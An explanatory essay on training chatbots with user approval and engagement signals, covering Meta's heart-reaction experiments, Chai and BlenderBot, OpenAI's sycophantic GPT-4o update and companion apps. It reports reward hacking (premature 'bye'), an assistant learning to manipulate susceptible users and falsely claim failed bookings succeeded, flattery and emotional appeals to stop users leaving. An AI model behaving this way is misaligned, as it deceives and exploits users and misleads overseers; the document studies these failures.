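Users rarely see two replies side by side, so Meta could not use paired comparisons. Instead, it trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a user will leave a heart on a reply, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so Meta raised their share to 10% of its million training examples.

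In 85% of comparisons, the classifier scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety score to counteract this.

The classifier predicted user approval very well. The team ran ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the classifier's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. A company with such a tool can estimate how users will react to a new version before any of them try it. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block versions that users would like less. In this way, user approval can influence which version a company releases even if the company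 never trains on approval data.

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score, based on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and 0.3 to safety. In training, the model generated four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the best score, while a penalty limited how far it could move from the original model. The A/B test then compared all three versions.

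| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Almost all replies still got no reaction, yet the training changed how the assistant wrote to everyone. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

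Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero. If the published scores are on the preference model's original scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Annotators would notice the loss of helpfulness only in a fairly large comparison. Safety violations on a set of test prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to about 12.7% in both retrained versions.

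The reward hacking mentioned earlier was the spread of "bye." In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to have a heart reaction. The classifier picked up this correlation, and the assistant learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish. This kind of reward hacking is easy to spot, but unwarranted reassurance is harder to find by searching for a word.

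Meta limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. The researchers also propose rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Approval against engagement

Training for approval made the assistant warmer, but both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a reply, such as an offer of further help, which give the user a reason to write again. A company trying to keep people talking would want more of these questions.

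Some users will be glad to get fewer closing questions, since many are padding, but others benefit from being asked. When a user wrote that their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts left out the question and offered encouragement and a list of resources. An assistant that asks fewer questions also learns less about a user's quarrel before giving advice.

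The paper does not report whether people came back more often to the heart-trained versions. An assistant that says goodbye too early may receive more hearts and still drive people away.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had earlier trained directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that predicted whether the user would carry on talking. The chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. The company reported conversations up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without this selection. In its best version, retention on day 30 was more than 30% higher. These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

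Chai also tried rewarding replies that users did not ask the chatbot to rewrite, on the assumption that a request for another version means the user disliked the first. A thirty-day test compared the two signals and a combination of both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
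| The user does not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer conversations produced the longest ones, but avoiding replies that people disliked had twice the effect on whether they returned a month later. In another of Chai's tests, selecting replies that users were likely to give the top rating of four stars had little effect on conversation length, changing the average by 1.2% with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the longer conversations benefited users. Their chatbot was also far weaker than current ones, and parts of the paper read like a draft, with a few numbers left blank.

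Training for replies can also make a chatbot less pleasant. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with conversations from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. For each chatbot message, they generated 20 candidates and used a classifier to select one. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people may be a good way to get another response. When the classifier instead predicted whether the user's reply would be joyful and at least five words long, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. Human judges preferred this version to the original chatbot but saw no clear improvement in the version selected for replies.

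A company's choice of signal therefore affects which faults its assistant develops. Rewarding heart reactions encouraged premature farewells at Meta, and rewarding messages that users replied to encouraged provocation in BlenderBot. The most flattering assistant may not be the one that holds the longest conversations, so the case against training on approval has to rest on how the approved replies affect users, whether or not they also increase use.

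### Manipulating only some users

The versions Meta trained on heart reactions became more cheerful with users in general, but an assistant could in principle learn to treat people differently according to what each one rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated, then used the updated version for the next round. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

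When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking setting, the tool failed, and users who could not see this gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

Real users would not all reward such behaviour, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most had backgrounds that implied they were independent, and they rated sound advice highly. The rest had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement of harmful behaviour highly. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

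The assistant learned to look for susceptible people without being programmed to. Each user's background was part of the text it received, and the assistant could earn the highest total score by giving each group what that group rewarded. The result also held when the background did not describe anyone as gullible, as long as something in it distinguished the two groups.

Such behaviour would be hard to catch with ordinary tests. Average approval goes up, and someone who reads a random sample of conversations will find nothing wrong in 98% of them. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their models and often found no change from the original model. In the version with 2% susceptible users, they found no differences.

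The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in examples from safety training improved the model's results on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting it taught the assistant a subtler tactic. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

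The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. The researchers decided which users would reward harm, and they concede that their setting for advice on risky acts was unrealistic. Some real users plausibly behave like the susceptible group, since Sharma's study of Claude found above-average ratings in conversations where people had taken on false beliefs. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, but all of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

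*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returned to three of the four settings with users of both kinds. It found that earlier safety training changes how much harm a model learns, but whether it reduces or increases that harm depends on how researchers design the setting. A company therefore could not assume that a model with good safety training would stay safe after further training on user ratings.

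### Meta's later use of reactions

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind another product, the company's AI characters, which people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured in week-long A/B tests as *breadth*, how regularly users engage, and *depth*, how much users engage if they engage at all. Of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

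The team tried predicting whether a user would leave a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and concluded that neither prediction was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Han's team had found much the same problem with hearts. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. The predictions also tended to reflect the user's good mood from earlier in the conversation, or the type of conversation, instead of the quality of the latest reply.

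Meta still used these signals to help select examples for fine-tuning, where they have less influence than they would as a direct reward. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Using annotators instead of users removed much of the noise, but the annotators still did not judge whether a reply would leave the user better off.

Optimising for a preference model can raise its scores while engagement falls, as happened with one Meta release. On real users' prompts, Meta's preference model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65% for successful versions. Yet in the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed it towards replies that the preference model could not score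 reliably, and they now treat a figure above 65% as a warning.

Meta noticed this failure because engagement fell. If version 12 had kept people talking by agreeing with them too readily, it would have passed the same test. The team also monitored safety, needless refusals, tone and formatting. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that a language model judged "preachy" fell from about 25% to under 18%. These changes may mean only that users got fewer pointless lectures, or they may mean that users also got less disagreement when they needed it. None of the published measures distinguishes between these possibilities.

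Other researchers are looking for more informative feedback than a heart or thumb rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on what users write in response to a reply and on their long-term conversation history. Users can explain in writing what was wrong with an answer, which they can't do by withholding a heart. The method improved results on reasoning and other tasks, but it still depends on users noticing that something is wrong. A long history also gives a model a lot of information about the user, and Williams's models needed only a short description to identify users they could manipulate.

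## How usage tests chose a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025

One of Meta's character models failed its live test because people used it less. By contrast, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well with the users who tried it first. OpenAI released it to everyone in April 2025, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily.

Two accounts describe what happened inside the company. OpenAI published one on 2 May, a week after the release. The other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff had recognised the problem before the release.

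### How the update won

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company and began closely tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The planned changes included better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI reports that each had looked beneficial on its own.

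One of these changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trying it was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI now believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Two changes can each pass a test alone and still fail in combination, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, while signals based on user reactions score the flattering reply three points higher. If one change moves 13% of the total weight to user reactions, the frank reply still wins, by 0.87 to 0.39. A second change of the same size would also be harmless alone. With both, user reactions carry 26% of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.74. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also suspects that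 ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases.

A version that staff called HH won an A/B test of the remaining candidates. OpenAI wrote only that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of the difference or the length of the test.

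The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly by such ratings when choosing between versions. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore look like an improvement.

### The testers' warning

Before the release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in a "vibe check". A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

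In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test finding. If the employees are right, though, the company had a more specific warning than it described in its post-mortem.

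OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check whether the testers were right. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but this work did not yet affect releases. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Nolan (2025) points out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour already included an instruction not to flatter users.

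The update did well in the company's offline tests and with users, but a few experts judged it less favourably. The company released it because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The choice was less foolish than it now looks, because expert testers can be wrong about what users need, and a company that lets a few employees overrule everyone else could end up with an assistant that suits only its staff. But the A/B test could measure only whether people liked HH and returned to it. The testers were judging whether HH behaved as a good assistant should, which a larger A/B test would not have settled.

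### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected users to notice little and planned no prominent announcement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Complaints began almost at once. In one screenshot that Nolan describes, a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes another in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was proud of them for deciding to come off their medication. Many of the posts were jokes, such as one in which a user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

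By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems of personality or honesty, even if A/B tests looked good.

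The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses". But on the Sunday of the rollback, Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI accepted some flattery rather than go back further, because the March update had also improved the model's mathematics, science and coding.

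OpenAI had warnings before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published findings that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months after the rollback. The same reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot explain crises that developed over months. If GPT-4o's flattery contributed to those crises, most of that contribution came from versions that caused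 no comparable outcry.

### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. In early live tests, OpenAI found sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the models that autumn found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

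Many users were angry. Some had lost, without notice, a model their work relied on, and others missed its manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt "human". Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying subscribers soon regained access. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

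User preference also continued to affect which model people got. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router, a program that sends each message to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company kept training the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

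The reported goal did not require flattery, since a company can reach such a target by making its product faster or more accurate. But Turley had linked the problem to the safer model's failure to connect with people, which gave staff a reason to make it warmer. The same month, Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. By late November, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

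After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these conditions. But because these users are a small share of the total, a change could be bad for a large number of vulnerable people and barely affect average usage figures.

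In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click ratings, the kind of data behind the April failure. The article also reports that this approach had significantly raised the number of daily users, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with its worst effects.

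OpenAI returned to user ratings less than eight months after the rollback, though it now had tests for sycophancy. This need not lead to the same result, since Meta's experiments with hearts showed that the side effects depend heavily on how much weight a company gives to approval. But OpenAI still found such data commercially attractive after the embarrassment of the rollback.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

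On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4o because its officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The company had credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, but by the time OpenAI retired it, few people were using it and the company faced lawsuits over deaths and mental breakdowns. The retirement is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a harmful model that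 was still bringing in users.

Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while The Decoder thought it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. Free users could not select it, and campaigners complained that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose it.

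Users protested intensely. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would stay available and how much notice users would get. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the campaign's posts. Some users said the model had helped them greatly. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Such testimony deserves the same treatment as the reports of crises. It shows that people sincerely believe GPT-4o helped them, but not what would have happened with another model.

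The campaign has continued on a smaller scale. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in late February with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version so that others could run it. This appears to be GG, one of the versions that Altman had found too sycophantic. OpenAI had not responded by October, and was due on 23 October to withdraw the oldest version still available to software developers.

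OpenAI has moved on to other models, but some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. The reporter's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

### Why people complained and came back

Users returned more often to HH in the test but denounced it within hours of its release. This happened partly because an A/B test averages over everyone, while public complaints come from the few people who feel strongly enough to write them.

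Suppose half of an assistant's users come back each day, and the company then makes the assistant more flattering. Most users do not notice, a large minority like the change, and a few cannot stand it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Reaction to the change | Users | Returned daily before | Return daily after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not notice | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Like it | 350 | 175 | 210 |
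| Hate it | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 525 |

A change to ChatGPT could raise daily use by 5% even if one user in twenty hated it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one in twenty would have been 25 million people. If one in a thousand of them had complained in public after a full release, there would have been 25,000 complaints. A test on a thousandth of all users would have produced 25 at the same rate, from people who did not know the company had given them a different version. Users who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to post about it in either case.

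The same person may also react differently over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared HH to New Coke, a sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won taste tests. Customers objected, and the company withdrew it as the main product within months. Piper guessed that a flattering answer tends to win when users compare two replies, but that constant flattery becomes unbearable. A longer test might have caught this if annoyed users stopped coming back, but not if they kept using ChatGPT for work and put up with the tone.

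Once HH was public, people could also compare the replies they got. Someone whom ChatGPT calls brilliant may believe it until they see it calling other people brilliant too. Some of the people who mocked HH were also using it heavily. Every absurd question they asked in the hope of a funny screenshot added to ChatGPT's message count, so the ridicule could have increased usage.

HH is good evidence that a version with a harmful trait can win a real usage test, but weaker evidence that it won because of that trait. HH also differed from its predecessor in memory and in the data it had learned from, and users may have come back for those improvements. Cheng's experiments isolated the effect of siding with the user, but they asked people whether they would return instead of measuring whether they did. Together, the usage test and the experiments make it likely that flattery contributed to HH's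 success, although nobody has published a figure for how much. OpenAI did not measure whether HH's users were worse off, so the evidence of harm from HH consists mainly of replies that would be dangerous to follow.

Public complaints worked quickly against HH, but only because people recognised the flattery and disliked it. Complaints can also push a company towards sycophancy. In August, three days of protest persuaded OpenAI to bring back the model it had just replaced with a less sycophantic one.

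## Features that prolong conversations and bring users back

OpenAI's Model Behavior team complained that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep the conversation going. An assistant that never flatters anyone can still keep users engaged by ending every reply with a question, remembering last week's chat, or pleading with them not to leave.

### Keeping a conversation going

Ending a reply with a question or offer gives the user something to answer. "Shall I turn this into a checklist?" takes one word to accept. In a hypothetical example, users write again after half of an assistant's replies, so the average conversation contains two replies. If closing questions raised that share to 60%, the average would rise by a quarter, to 2.5. Critics object that users may not have wanted the extra replies, and that message counts don't distinguish padding from questions a doctor might ask, such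 as "How long have you had the pain?"

There is little direct evidence on closing questions in ordinary chats. The effect of a chatbot's last message is easier to measure after the user has said goodbye, because the user had not planned to write anything more. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in companion chatbots in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23% of conversations across three sets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

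The researchers, led from Harvard Business School, then held 1,200 short chats on six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, they sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply. On five of the apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai), 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that it would suffer if abandoned, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, made no such appeals in its replies to 200 farewells.

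The audit does not show whether the companies intended these replies. A chatbot playing a possessive character might produce them simply because its training text contains many such scenes. But Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid them.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows both sets of results.

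| Reply to the farewell | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
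| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye, but for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of "one more thing" worked by making people curious. In a repeat of the experiment, people who received it scored about 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 51 for those who got an ordinary goodbye, though both groups expected to enjoy carrying on about equally. The harsher appeals made people angry, and some wrote back to object. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who told the pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

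Readers in the later experiment judged all five appeals more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Pleading and grabbing also made them want to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" hook did neither, although it kept people chatting six times as long as an ordinary goodbye. A company that watched for complaints would therefore drop pleading and grabbing but might well keep the hook, which was the most effective appeal.

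An extra 80 seconds does little harm, and the experiment did not test whether anyone came back the next day. The greater worry is people who have been attached to a companion for a long time. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite Replika users who described "guilt and shame" at abandoning a companion by deleting or neglecting their account. Guilt had no measurable effect in the Harvard experiment, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to form a bond. Knox and colleagues argue that relationships with chatbots lack a natural end, and suggest that designers could create one. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, had an ending in which they grew up, found a partner and moved away. The paper does not test its hypotheses.

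### Bringing people back

A language model keeps no record of earlier chats. Companies give an assistant **memory** by storing past conversations, or summaries of them, and adding these to the text the model receives. Users no longer have to explain their job or family in every chat, but they would have to do so again if they switched to a rival product. Critics suspect that memory also makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user, which could deepen the user's attachment and lead them to reveal secrets.

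*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot's memory affects how close people feel to it and how much they disclose. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. The chatbot had either a summary of their earlier sessions, a profile based on a survey, or no personal information. Participants felt closer to it as the days passed, but memory made no difference to how close they felt. Memory may have led them to reveal more, because the number of personal details they shared rose faster with it. They shared an average of 3.3 details a session with memory and 3.0 without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants reported no difference in how much they disclosed.

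People can also come to feel understood by a chatbot that has no memory of their earlier conversations. In the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, that feeling grew even though the researchers wiped the chat history after each conversation.

Personal information seems to make advice more useful, or at least more welcome. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. When the model had the person's details, 78% of those who sought advice later said they had followed it, compared with 74% when it did not. Two to three weeks later, the first group also reported higher well-being than the second.

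This evidence does not establish whether memory increases retention. Akbulut and colleagues paid people to return each day, so their trial could not show who would have come back without payment.

**Warmth** is the other main attraction. A company can write a persona for its assistant, with a name, a sense of humour and an invented past. A friendly manner makes it easier for people to raise an embarrassing problem, but it may also lead them to feel obliged to spend time with the product, as they would with a friend.

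*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of warmth, by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions.

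In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness were about the same throughout. Yet people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Memory mostly had no effect, though it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend.

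A company that chose between these versions after one session would overestimate how much people would keep liking the warm ones. It probably wouldn't choose the warmest, which put people off. People liked the moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the level people found most attractive.

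An assistant can also **start the conversation itself**. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that companion apps send messages such as "How are you feeling" and "Are you mad at me?". Either message can bring back someone who had no plan to open the app, and the second also invites them to comfort the program even though it isn't hurt.

Personal agents launched in 2026, such as Meta's Muse, have more practical reasons to message users first. An agent that shops for its user may need approval for a purchase or find that a price has dropped. A user who opens the app to read such a message may have saved an hour of searching. If the agent then suggests three more things to buy, the visit serves the company better than the user, particularly when the company earns a commission. The visit counts equally as engagement in either case. The DeepMind and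 Oxford trials cannot show how such messages affect people, because participants in both chatted on a daily schedule.

### Why the heaviest users fared worst

ChatGPT's voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how the product affects users' emotional well-being. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when outside testers tried the more human-sounding voice in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI then ran a longer trial with researchers at MIT.

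Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

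People used the expressive voice longest, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Because the researchers assigned the voices at random, this is good evidence that a more expressive design increases use. Voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, although this advantage faded with heavy use.

Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but it ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28 across individuals. People who spent more time ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score.

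Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues chose how long to chat, so the trial does not establish that long use made people lonelier. Whatever led some of them to chat more may also have made them lonelier. Suppose 100 people in a month-long trial of 1,000 go through a break-up after it begins. They chat for ten minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 3, while everyone else chats for five minutes and finishes at 2. The heavy users end up a point lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this difference, because the break-up came later.

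Two of the outcomes also overlap with their supposed cause. Someone who uses a chatbot excessively will score higher for problematic use almost by definition. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but that does not show a benefit either, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. According to the paper, holidays or the season could explain the change.

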